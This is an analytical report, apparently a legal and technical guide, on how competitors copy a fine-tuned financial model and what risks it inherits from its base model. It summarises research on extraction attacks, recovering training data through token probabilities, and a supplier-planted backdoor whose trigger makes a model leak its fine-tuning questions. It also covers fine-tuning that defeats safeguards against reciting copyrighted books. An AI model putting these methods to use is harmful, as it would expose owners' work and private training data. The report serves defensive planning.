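The firm should exempt breaches of the training ban from its liability cap and from any exclusion of lost profits. It could also agree damages in advance, as X did in its 2024 terms, which charge $15,000 for every million posts that someone collects beyond its limits. At that rate, the damages for 5,000 answers would be $75. The firm could justify a higher sum by the cost of its analysts' time. At $100 an hour, 5,000 answers that take twenty minutes each would cost about $167,000 to write. A court may refuse to enforce the figure if it looks like a penalty, and a competitor will argue that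 the model wrote these answers in seconds.

The firm may need other remedies more than money. It can require a customer that breaks the ban to delete the saved answers, stop using any model trained on them, and let an independent expert inspect its training records. If the terms require arbitration, they should still let the firm ask a court for an urgent order, as OpenAI's terms do for unauthorised use of its services.

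## How much can be copied through outputs, and how much a known base model helps

The financial firm's ban on training is worth enforcing only if a competitor gains something by breaking it. What a competitor can learn from 5,000 answers depends on how much the firm's analysts put into the product, which base model the firm chose, and whether the competitor can get the same one.

### What a fine-tuned model inherits

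Inherited exposure means any risk that a product takes on from its base model. The first technical risk comes from the interface, because customers still send and receive text after fine-tuning changes the model's weights. A competitor can therefore try any method for copying general language models on the fine-tuned one. If the host also returns extra information, such as the probability of each word, the competitor can collect that too. Known weaknesses in the base model, such as prompts that get around its refusals, may also carry over.

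The larger problem is that a copier may be able to start from the same base model as the firm. With LoRA, a weight matrix in the product is the base developer's W plus the firm's BA, so a competitor that downloads W only has to learn an update that behaves like BA.

A competitor can often easily find out which base model to download. Many developers name theirs, and the Llama 3.1 licence requires those who build on the model to display "Built with Llama". A closed base gives more protection because outsiders can't download GPT or Claude. A competitor might be able to tune the same closed model through its provider's service, but it would first have to accept the provider's terms, and OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service.

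### The size of the difference

A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models of about 8 billion weights, holds 16,777,216 of them. A rank-16 LoRA update to that matrix consists of one matrix of 4,096 by 16 and another of 16 by 4,096. Together they hold 131,072 weights, or 128 times fewer. For a matrix with d rows and k columns, an update of rank r is smaller by a factor of

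$$\frac{dk}{r(d+k)}$$

The number of questions a copier needs depends on what the update taught the model, so a copier with the same base does not necessarily need 128 times fewer. Suppose one firm trains a rank-16 update that makes the model state every figure in thousands of euros and end each answer with a risk rating. A few dozen answers would probably be enough to teach a copy the pattern. Another firm trains an update of the same size that stores its analysts' private estimates for 3,000 small companies. A copier can learn each estimate only by asking about that company, so it needs thousands of questions, however few weights the update has.

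Nor does the copier have to recover the firm's actual B and A. Multiplying B by any invertible matrix S with r rows and r columns, and A by its inverse, leaves the update unchanged:

$$BA = (BS)(S^{-1}A)$$

No set of answers could therefore reveal which pair the firm has. It is more useful to the copier that very different updates can give almost identical answers to the questions customers ask, because the copier needs to find only one of them. The number of weights limits what the firm can have changed, but only experiments can show how many questions someone must ask to make a copy.

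### Copying a model from its answers

The classic experiment used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Developers add a small output layer to BERT and fine-tune the whole model to classify text or pick an answer out of a passage, rather than to write text. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, fine-tuned the large version for four tasks and then tried to copy each resulting model. Their attacker had the same public BERT but none of the fine-tuning data. It sent each model Wikipedia text adjusted to fit the task, then trained its own BERT on the outputs.

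| Task | Queries | Approximate cost | Original's score | Copy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a sentence is positive or negative | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 91.4% |
| Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 77.8% |
| Find the answer to a question in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 86.1 |
| Answer yes or no from a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | 66.8% |
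| The same, with 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | 72.7% |

(For the passage-finding task the score is F1, which measures word overlap with the right answer.)

All the targets had the same base and about the same number of weights, yet some were much easier to copy than others. On the positive-or-negative task, a copy made with a tenth of the queries still scored 89.6%. The copy for the sentence-pair task was more than six points short of its target even with ten times as many queries.

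The yes-or-no result is worse than it looks. Someone who always gave the commoner answer would score 62.1%, so the cheap copy captured only about a third of the original's advantage over guessing, and the expensive one about three quarters. A similar correction matters for any fine-tuned product, because the copier's starting point is the untouched base and not zero. The share of the firm's own contribution that a copy has acquired is roughly

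$$\frac{\text{copy} - \text{base}}{\text{product} - \text{base}}$$

If the base model alone answers 60% of test questions well, the firm's product 85% and the copy 80%, the copy reproduces 80% of the improvement from fine-tuning. If the base model alone answers 78% well, the same copy reproduces less than 30% of the improvement. In both cases, the competitor could advertise 94% of the product's performance.

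The attacker's queries could be nonsense. When Krishna and colleagues sent strings of random words instead of Wikipedia text, the copy of the positive-or-negative classifier still reached 90.1%, and the passage-finding copy reached 79.1. Hiding the probabilities and returning only the winning label also made little difference, lowering the scores of the three copies they retested by less than one percentage point each.

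The copies resembled the originals much less on unusual input. On new questions built from Wikipedia text in the same way as the training queries, the overlap between the passage-finding copy and its original was only 59.2. The attacker had therefore acquired a useful skill but had not reproduced all of the original's behavior.

These models were also narrow and had short outputs. A financial product that writes a page of analysis has much more behaviour to copy, but each page provides more information for training the copy than a single label does.

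### What probabilities add when the base is public

Hiding probabilities made little difference when the attacker trained on the answers. But a copier that has the base model can also use the probabilities to solve for part of the product's model directly. *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) studied products in which a public base turns each input into a list of n numbers, y. A small private layer then computes a score for each label i by multiplying y by a row of weights a_i and adding a constant b_i.

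If the firm left the base frozen, the copier can run any question through its own download and obtain exactly the same y. The product then returns the log probability p_i of each label, which is the label's score minus a normalising term. That term is the same for every label, so subtracting one log probability from another removes it:

$$p_i - p_1 = (a_i - a_1) \cdot y + (b_i - b_1)$$

The copier knows everything here except the differences in weights and constants. Each question gives one linear equation for each label beyond the first, so n + 1 suitable questions are enough in theory to solve for all the differences. The copier needs only these differences, because they determine every probability the product returns.

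In the experiments, about n questions were enough for the positive-or-negative task, and the sentence-pair task took twice as many. The smaller standard version of BERT describes each input with 768 numbers (n = 768), so 1,536 questions were enough to make copies that agreed with the original on every test input for either task. A customer could send that many ordinary questions without looking suspicious. If the product had returned only its winning label, the copier would have learned from each answer that one score was higher than the others, but not by how much, and could not have set up the equations.

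The method works much less well once the firm has fine-tuned the base itself. The copier's y then only approximates the product's, and the approximation gets worse the more training changes the base. For the positive-or-negative task, a copy built from 1,821 questions agreed with its original about 10% less often than a copy trained in the ordinary way on 67,349. For the sentence-pair task, the algebra did badly. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues did better by first training a copy in the ordinary way and then using that copy's y in the equations, which raised accuracy by up to 3% and agreement by up to 4% without further questions.

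Most fine-tuned language products are less exposed to copying, because LoRA adapters are usually added to many layers. The risk is more serious for a firm that keeps an open base model frozen and trains only a small classifier on top, for example to flag suspicious accounts.

Probabilities can also reveal part of a closed model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 and without the weights of any base model. They also found the exact internal width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost under $2,000 in queries.

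*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains why this is possible. A model's last layer expands a short list of internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The sets of scores vary in only as many independent directions as there are internal numbers, no matter how many sets an attacker collects. The attacker can count these directions to find the model's width and use them to recover the layer, apart from an ambiguity like the one between BA and (BS)(S⁻¹A), which are equal. The paper also shows that the same kind of data can reveal a bottleneck beneath the last layer.

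Nobody can run a product from its last layer alone. If the financial firm's adapter leaves that layer unchanged, the attack recovers only the base developer's work, which a competitor already has if the base is open. The width could still help someone guess which base an unlabelled product uses.

### Whether it has to be the same base

The most direct test of this is *StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025), which trained rank-4 LoRA adapters on a public image model to classify five kinds of picture. The attacker knew the category names but had none of the training photographs. It generated pictures from the names, sent up to 10,000 queries to the original classifier, and trained its own adapter on either the same public model or a different one. The table gives the copy's accuracy as a share of the original's.

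| Pictures | Same base | Different base |
|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 83% | 57% |
| Everyday objects | 95% | 69% |
| Indoor scenes | 97% | 76% |
| Food | 88% | 49% |
| Flowers | 89% | 62% |

The abstract presents the best figure, 96.6%, as applying even when the attacker has a different base model. In the results, that figure appears only for the same base, and the best figure for a different base is 76.1%. The gap was much larger with an older method that queried the target with unrelated web photographs. For birds, the copy reached 81% of the original's accuracy from the same base and 8% from the other base.

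This looks like strong evidence that a matching base matters, but two features of the experiment make it hard to say how much. The different base was trained on a smaller set of images by another method, so it may simply have been a worse starting point for these tasks. Some of the copy's accuracy also came from the attacker's own tools, because the attack trains on synthetic images, labeled with the names used to generate them, before querying the target.

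Krishna and colleagues had earlier separated the two explanations better. Their target for the passage-finding task was the large version of BERT, and copies of it scored as follows:

- 86.1 when the attacker started from the same large BERT
- 81.2 when it started from the smaller BERT
- 89.2 when it started from XLNet, a different and stronger model

The stronger base produced the better copy even though it did not match the target's base. Matching did help a copier that was limited to the smaller BERT, but by less than two points. That copier scored 83.0 when the target also used the smaller BERT, although that target was presumably the worse teacher.

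Having no pretrained base lowered scores far more. A small network that started from random weights scored 54.0 with Wikipedia queries, and adding a ready-made table of word meanings raised this to 58.9. The same network reached 79.5 when the researchers gave it BERT's answers to the task's original questions, so it had the capacity to learn the task. It apparently lacked the knowledge of language needed to learn from poor questions.

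A copier therefore seems to gain more from a good base model than from using the original model's base, although experiments on labels and pictures can't establish an exact ratio. This weakens the protection a firm can expect from keeping its base secret. If the firm tuned an open model two years ago, a competitor might do better by starting from a newer one. Even a closed base may not keep copiers at a disadvantage if open models are nearly as good at the firm's task.

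Wang and colleagues tested a copier that started from a different base model but had the target's own training pictures, which is better access than any real attacker would have. The copy still differed from the target more on unrelated pictures than on pictures from the task. Differences outside the task may not matter to a competitor who uses the copy only for that task, such as one selling financial analysis.

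### Recovering the private training data

A competitor may want the analysts' questions and answers themselves. It can then compare the product's outputs with the base model's, since information that appears only in the product's outputs probably came from fine-tuning.

In *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Li and colleagues (2025) found that simply querying a fine-tuned model doesn't work well for recovering its training data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and sent it 10,000 queries from its training data. None of its answers exactly matched the training answer. The average overlap was 0.146 on BLEU, which scores the similarity of word sequences from 0 to 1.

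But when the researchers gave the model the correct preceding text and had it predict only the next token, it was right 83% of the time in a sample of 100. The model had retained much of the data, but a single different word near the start of an answer could make the rest diverge from the correct text.

Their own method looks for points where the model's prediction was uncertain, explores the alternatives and compares them with what a base model would write. The attacker needs the product's token probabilities and must already know all or part of the question. Thirteen of 14 companies that sell access to models either returned these probabilities or planned to. On models tuned with 3,000 mathematics examples, the method raised the average overlap from 0.390 to 0.445 when the attacker knew the whole question. When the attacker knew the answer and tried to recover the question, the overlap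 reached only 0.227.

The attacker gained little from knowing the exact base model. In a test with 100 queries, the overlap was 0.465 when the attacker compared the fine-tuned model with its real base, 0.463 with Gemma and 0.455 with ChatGLM3. It was 0.387 when the attacker queried the fine-tuned model repeatedly without comparing it with another model. Li and colleagues studied only full fine-tuning, so these figures may not hold for LoRA.

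Even an attacker who sees only a model's text and doesn't know its base can recover some training data. Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested such an attack in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*. They tuned four open models on about 5,000 examples, then asked each model for questions on a list of mathematics and coding topics, allowing up to 100 answers per topic. An ordinary fine-tuned Qwen model with 14 billion weights reproduced 2.4% of its training questions, or about 120, almost word for word.

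That share rose to 8.8% when the attacker had first slipped 50 manipulated examples into the training data. An attacker could realistically do this to a company that trains on its customers' conversations. The best filter the researchers tried missed most of the planted examples. The financial firm avoids this risk as long as only its analysts write the training data. If it later trains on customers' chats, a competitor with an account could influence how much the next version leaks.

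In this research, the most serious risk that a fine-tuned model inherits from its base comes from the base's supplier. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that a supplier can train a hidden behaviour into a model before releasing it, so that a particular instruction makes the model repeat questions from its training data. After a downstream developer fine-tunes the model on private data, the model also repeats questions from that data. The supplier needs only an ordinary account with the finished product to collect them.

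The researchers tested models of 3 to 32 billion weights on two sets of 5,000 examples, one of which included financial questions. In the best realistic case, the attacker recovered 76.3% of the questions word for word. This required 2,000 answers for each likely opening word, so trying 50 words could require 100,000 answers. When the attacker knew all the real opening words, the best result rose to 94.9%. From a smaller Qwen model, the attacker recovered 9.1% of one set's questions without tampering and 39.6% with it.

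The altered models did as well as the untouched ones on standard tests, so a firm wouldn't notice the change from their performance. Probing can reveal the hidden behaviour if the firm happens to use wording similar to the trigger, but Zhang and colleagues defeated that check by choosing a meaningless phrase. They built the altered models themselves, so their results show that a supplier could do this but aren't evidence that any supplier has.

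The attack depends on a setting in the fine-tuning software. By default, several popular tools train the model to predict the question as well as the answer, which makes it memorise the questions. A firm that trains on its own machines can change that setting. A firm that uses a provider's fine-tuning service may not know what the setting is, but it has less reason to fear this attack because the provider already has the data.

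An attacker who has stolen only the dataset's questions can put them to the product and save the answers. The questions may be worth little if the firm's customers mostly ask predictable things about public companies, but they are worth more if they show which unusual risks its analysts have learned to look for.

### What copying gains in practice

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT were somewhat reassuring for developers of large models. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitations' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. On tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning, however, broad imitation closed little or none of the gap between the open models and ChatGPT. The copies had mainly learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised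 style, and the raters had often missed errors in their answers. The researchers concluded that a developer would gain more from improving its base model than from imitation.

Base models have since improved, and teacher models now write out their reasoning. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues collected reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model for 1,000 questions and trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on them. The share of problems it solved on a 30-problem American mathematics contest rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers made it generate longer reasoning. The base model probably already had much of the necessary mathematical knowledge and learned from the traces how to use it.

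DeepSeek reported a similar benefit in 2025 from distilling its own R1 model. A Qwen model of the same size, trained on R1's outputs, solved 73% of the same contest's problems. When DeepSeek trained the Qwen base by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers as it practises, the model solved 47%. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples for the distillation, which required no one else's permission.

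So we can no longer conclude from the 2023 result that distillation transfers only style, at least for reasoning with checkable answers. But these gains are for students much weaker than their teachers, so they don't show how much a lab would gain from Claude's answers if its own model were nearly as good as Claude.

We also can't infer from the volume of queries how much Claude's answers helped DeepSeek. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of Anthropic's February total, but 150 times the number of examples in the s1 experiment. They could have been valuable if even a small fraction contained good reasoning on hard problems, but were of very little use if most were repeated attempts or requests to check formatting. DeepSeek's larger September total is ambiguous for the same reason. The useful comparison would be between two versions of the same DeepSeek model, one trained with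 Claude's answers and one without, and only DeepSeek could make it.

Another source of evidence is what happens when a model's answers become harder to get. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Zhipu missed its planned November release of its GLM-5.5 model. Two people familiar with the matter described the delay, and one said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible.

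That would mean Zhipu relied on other companies' outputs enough that losing them disrupted its schedule. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one anonymous person who named the safeguards as only part of the cause. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the existing model Zhipu built GLM-5.4 on, and a model that large could run late for many reasons. The Business Times also reported that new American limits on overseas computing could push the release into 2027. Zhipu still released GLM-5.4 that month, and says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion weights.

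The evidence supports the view that distillation saves some labs time and money, but not the American agencies' stronger claim that it is the core of the Chinese labs' strategy.

### Whether a specialist is easier to copy

Most of this evidence suggests that a narrow product is easier to copy than a general one. In 2023, when broad imitation of ChatGPT failed, Gudibande and colleagues found that copying it on one specific task was much more practical. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a study of copying models that grade other models' answers, describes an attack called Model Leeching that copied ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's ability to answer questions about passages of text. The attackers trained a far smaller model, RoBERTa-large from 2019, on ChatGPT's answers and reported an F1 score of 87% for about $50 in queries.

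A narrow product has fewer kinds of question to cover, so a copier with a fixed budget can ask more of each kind. The copier can also choose more useful questions. Zhao and colleagues report that early attacks took millions of queries, and that later ones take far fewer by picking the questions likely to reveal most. *Let Them Steal* (2026), which proposes a trap for copiers, cites recent work that uses this approach to copy a model's knowledge of a single field. It also cites a 2022 experiment in which the copy outperformed the original model on some benchmarks.

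Copies tend to diverge from the original on unusual or unrelated input, but this also matters less to someone who wants a specialist model. A copy of Claude with this flaw would disappoint customers who use Claude for many kinds of tasks, whereas a bank would judge a copy of the financial product on financial questions.

Still, none of these experiments copied a narrow product and a general one with the same budget, and a narrow field can contain much that follows no pattern. If the firm's advantage is a consistent method, such as which ratios its analysts compute and when they distrust a company's cash flow, a good base model could learn most of it from 5,000 answers. If the advantage is a file of private judgements about particular companies, the copy learns only about the companies in the questions. Its answers about other companies may be guesses written in the same confident style, which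 a competitor without its own analysts would have trouble noticing.

The firm is also protected because a copy goes out of date. A copy trained on last spring's answers has no information about what a company reported this autumn. If the product looks up new filings and the analysts' latest notes each time a customer asks a question, the competitor can imitate how the product interprets them, but must still get the filings and write the notes itself, or keep collecting new answers.

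## Legal and supply problems passed down from the base model

The financial firm's base model can cause legal and supply problems even if no competitor copies the product. The model may contain other people's text, and its developer can stop supplying it.

### Copyrighted text the firm never supplied

Base models memorise some of the text they learn from, and their developers then train them not to recite it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning for a harmless-looking task can undo that later training. They cut books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn a summary back into the original passage, much as a writing assistant expands notes.

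The researchers tested the tuned models on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors, none of which was in the fine-tuning data for its test. They sampled 100 answers for each summary. In one experiment, the model had trained on other books by the same author. In another, it had trained only on Haruki Murakami's books and was tested on books by 32 other authors. The score is the percentage of a book's words that fall within runs of five or more consecutive words that the model also produced. It excludes phrases the model could have taken from the summary.

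| Comparison | Average score |
|---|---|
| Two unrelated books | 0.9 |
| A tuned model's answers about one book, compared with an unrelated book | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 7.4 |
| Models tuned on the same author | 35.2 |
| Models tuned on Murakami, tested on other authors | 48.5 |

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's output matched the books no more than chance would explain, and the longest match was at most 26 words. After fine-tuning, the longest match exceeded 460 words.

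The averages overstate the risk to a typical book. In the Murakami experiment, 77% of the matching words were in runs of five to nine words, many of which are probably stock phrases. Runs of 50 words or more covered a little under 3% of an average book. But GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs that long. Popular books generally scored higher, and their authors and publishers are the most likely to sue.

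Tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, made the models reproduce about as much of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* as tuning on Murakami's copyrighted novels did. Tuning on machine-written stories made them reproduce very little. Liu and colleagues think this is because the models had almost certainly seen Woolf's novels in their original training, so tuning on them reactivated the recall of memorized text. However, they ran this comparison on only one book, and machine-written stories differ from Woolf's novels in other ways besides whether the models had seen them before.

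The experiment with Llama 3.1 is more direct, because Meta published the model both before and after training it to follow instructions. The earlier version scored as high as 92. The later version scored between 10.5 and 24.5, and tuning it on Murakami raised that to between 49.7 and 80.3. The text was already in the weights before this tuning. In a LoRA product, the passages are in the base developer's weights, W, and the small update BA only makes the model more likely to produce them. A downstream developer could therefore read all of its own training data without finding the text its product reproduces.

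The financial firm's risk is probably lower than these scores suggest. The researchers trained their models to reproduce exact passages, and every prompt named an author to imitate. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Expand on Summaries Unearths Pretraining Texts*, an article on the study, notes that they gave no results without that instruction. The firm's 5,000 answers are also new text the base model had never seen. The firm would take a bigger risk if it added published news reports or broker research and trained the model to expand notes into full articles. A customer might then receive someone else's paragraphs without asking for them. About 40% of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the one summarized.

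### Who would be liable

If the product gives a bank several paragraphs of a newspaper article, the newspaper could sue the firm. In the United States, a company can infringe copyright without knowing it. For each work registered in time, a court can award between $750 and $30,000, or less if the infringement was innocent and up to $150,000 if it was wilful. If the bank only asked about a company's debt, the firm could not convincingly argue that the bank made the copy by asking for it.

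The newspaper could also sue the base developer for copying the article during training, and perhaps for keeping a copy in the weights. Courts have disagreed about the second claim. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), the English High Court found no infringement because the image model did not store its training pictures. The same month, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, and that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible when the models reproduced them.

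Liu and colleagues, including the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, argue that the English court might have decided differently if it had seen evidence of stored copies. If courts accept this, a firm that downloads a base model, unlike one that only queries a hosted model, also copies whatever books and articles are in it. The researchers add that a developer whose safeguards are easy to defeat may have a weaker fair-use defence, though the base developer would presumably reply that the downstream developer defeated them.

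### What the indemnities cover

OpenAI promises to cover the legal costs and damages of customers that use its models through software if a third party claims that the output infringes its rights. This promise, called an indemnity, still applies after fine-tuning unless the customer had no right to use its fine-tuning files. A company that tuned GPT-4o on Murakami's novels without permission would therefore not be covered, while one that tuned it on Woolf's novels would meet this condition even if the model later reproduced passages from Atwood's.

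Two other exclusions are more dangerous for the financial firm. OpenAI won't pay if the firm or its users should have known that the output was likely to infringe, so the firm could lose its cover if a bank employee asks for the text of a paywalled article. OpenAI also excludes output "modified, transformed, or used in combination with" products or services that it didn't provide. Almost every downstream product combines the model's output with the developer's own software, so this exclusion, read literally, could leave most of OpenAI's business customers without protection. The firm should ask OpenAI to confirm in writing that it covers the product as sold.

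Amazon is more explicit about customised models. Its August 2026 terms, as recorded by ConductAtlas, list models made with Amazon Nova Forge, its service for customising Nova models, among the indemnified services. Customers can also customise Nova with other tools in Amazon SageMaker, but AWS doesn't count the results as Nova Forge models, so a customer using them should ask whether it has the same cover. Like OpenAI, Amazon doesn't cover claims that arise because the customer's own data infringed someone's rights, according to ConductAtlas.

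AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* says that other companies' models on Bedrock may come with the seller's own licence. A firm that tunes such a model needs to find out whether Amazon, the seller or neither will defend it against legal claims. A firm that downloads a model under Apache 2.0 gets no indemnity from the licence, which provides the model "as is".

### Building on a model with disputed origins

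In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without disclosing its base. After users noticed references to Kimi, Cursor confirmed that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot also confirmed this, congratulated Cursor, and said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership".

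A Cursor executive said that the Kimi base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2. Kimi's share of the product's ability could be larger, because later training may depend heavily on what the base can already do. Cursor used the same Kimi model for Composer 2.5 in May, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026).

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Moonshot of training Kimi K2 on GPT-4o's outputs and Kimi K3 on Claude Fable's. Their account of Moonshot doesn't mention K2.5. Moonshot made K2.5 by training K2's base version further, so any GPT-4o outputs used to train that base version would have affected K2.5 and, through it, Composer. If Moonshot used the outputs only in K2's later training, K2.5 didn't inherit their effects through the weights, although Moonshot could have used them again to train K2.5.

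The charge against Alibaba is less specific, because the agencies say distillation improved the Qwen family but don't name a version. Their general accusation goes back to late 2024, but the only period they give for Alibaba is late 2025. A downstream developer that uses an older Qwen model can therefore more easily reassure a worried customer than one that uses a 2026 release.

Most legal claims over distillation would not reach a company like Cursor that builds on the resulting model. Cursor didn't make Moonshot's promises to OpenAI or Anthropic, and a computer-fraud claim is against whoever obtained the access. A copyright claim by the labs is no more promising, because probably no one owns the copyright in a model's ordinary answers.

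A trade-secret claim could go further. The Defend Trade Secrets Act covers anyone who uses a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone else acquired it improperly. A company that innocently built on Kimi K3 in July might therefore find it harder to claim ignorance after the agencies' September advisory. Anthropic would still have to identify a secret in Claude's answers, such as a full reasoning trace, and show that the company's product used it, which would be difficult for a product two steps removed from Claude. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive has a similar rule for goods that benefit significantly from a misused secret, but courts may let an innocent user pay compensation instead of ordering it to stop.

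Sanctions could affect a downstream developer that has done nothing wrong. Putting a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List doesn't by itself stop anyone from downloading its models. The department added Zhipu in January 2025, yet Google Cloud offers Zhipu's GLM 5.2. Freezing a company's property, which H.R. 8283 would allow, would be more serious because Americans generally couldn't pay that company. This would hurt a business with a commercial deal for Kimi more than one that had downloaded the weights for free.

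Customers can also reject a product over its base model for reasons that wouldn't hold up in court. A bank may ban all Chinese models, regardless of how they were trained. Some buyers can also object to an American base. Just Security notes that the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Cursor had permission to use Kimi but was still criticized for not disclosing it as the base.

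The base model may also have hidden flaws. The agencies advise American labs to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. If a Chinese lab unknowingly trains on altered answers, companies that build on its model could inherit the errors.

Cursor may be able to escape these problems. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company is training new models from scratch on SpaceX's hardware. The financial firm could not afford to train a model from scratch.

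### When the base model disappears

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

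The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models could find the same software flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

Fable also came back with a stricter filter, which flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to another model, Opus 4.8. A product built on Fable could therefore give different answers after the suspension, and its developer would need to retest it.

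Anthropic's notices don't mention fine-tuned versions, but a provider that switches off a base model would normally have to switch off any versions tuned from it. Even if the provider let the firm download its LoRA matrices, B and A, the firm couldn't use them without W. It couldn't attach them to another company's model either, because they would often be the wrong size and, even if they fitted, they would have been trained to correct one particular W. With full fine-tuning, the provider holds a complete set of altered weights, and the firm has nothing to run unless it can export them.

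Retirement has the same effect but usually comes with notice, which gives a firm time to train and test a replacement. Fable's users had no time to do this.

| Event | Provider holds the tuned weights | Firm has downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Developer retires the base | The product stops on the retirement date | The product keeps running, without further updates |
| Government restricts the hosted base | The product can stop the same day | Existing copies keep running unless the order also covers the firm or its host |
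| Provider closes the firm's account | The product stops | The firm moves to another host or its own machines |
| Court rules that the base contains infringing copies | The provider has to respond first | The firm may have to delete or replace its own copy |

Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. The US government could try to restrict open models in other ways, but Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings leave it little room to do so.

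It is hard to predict whether the government will block another hosted model. Its June executive order on AI disclaims mandatory licensing, yet the Commerce Department took a commercial model offline ten days later, a tension that the law firm Spencer Fane calls striking in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The administration then drew up a voluntary framework for the most capable models but hadn't published it by October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

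The uncertainty may matter most to firms with customers abroad. *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (Axios, 2026) cites an industry source who said foreign buyers would find it harder to commit to American AI. But the June order applied only to Anthropic's two newest and strongest models. If an older, smaller model can analyse company accounts well enough, it is probably a safer base.

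### What to check before choosing a base

The firm can test the model for memorized text before launch. It should describe well-known articles and reports in its field, sample many answers to each description, and search the answers for long passages that match the originals. Liu and colleagues needed 100 samples per excerpt to get their scores. Running the same test on the untuned model shows how much the tuning increased recitation. The firm should repeat the test whenever it retunes the model. It should also keep the provider's filters on, to catch recited text and to avoid losing an indemnity.

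For an open model, the firm should record the exact version and its release date so it can tell whether a later accusation concerns that version. If it rents the model from a host, it can ask the host to promise that it has the right to supply the model, and to pay if that proves false. The firm should also ask its main customers which base models they won't accept, and tell them which one it has chosen. Not disclosing the base model is risky because technical tests of a model's ancestry can sometimes reveal it.

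For a hosted model, the firm needs to know the retirement date, how much notice it will get and whether it can export the tuned weights. Amazon gives customers exclusive use of their customised Nova models, but that is not a promise to keep running them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls might help a firm restore service to some customers after an order like June's, but only if its provider can also distinguish those customers from the rest.

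The firm's best protection against losing its base model is the training set, because the 5,000 answers belong to the firm and work with any model. It can use them to tune a second base model downloaded under Apache 2.0, and run both versions on the same test questions every few months. The backup would come without an indemnity and might give slightly worse answers, but the firm could switch its customers to it on the day the main model went offline.

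## Access controls and monitoring at each layer

The financial firm's best legal claims depend on conduct it has to detect when it happens, such as the use of a false name or a customer's return after a ban. Suppose the firm has 3,000 users at 200 banks and funds, and its product runs on a model it tuned through a provider. Every user's question reaches the provider under the firm's account, so the provider can't tell which of the 3,000 users is the competitor.

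### What each party can see and block

A base developer that runs the model sees all the questions and answers, and can compare the firm's traffic with that of its other business customers. If someone sends similar questions through ten companies' products, the base developer may be the only party able to notice. But it doesn't know who the firm's users are, so it can't easily tell fifty analysts at a bank from fifty accounts that belong to one competitor. To stop one copier, it may have to suspend the firm's whole account, which would cut off 200 customers from the product.

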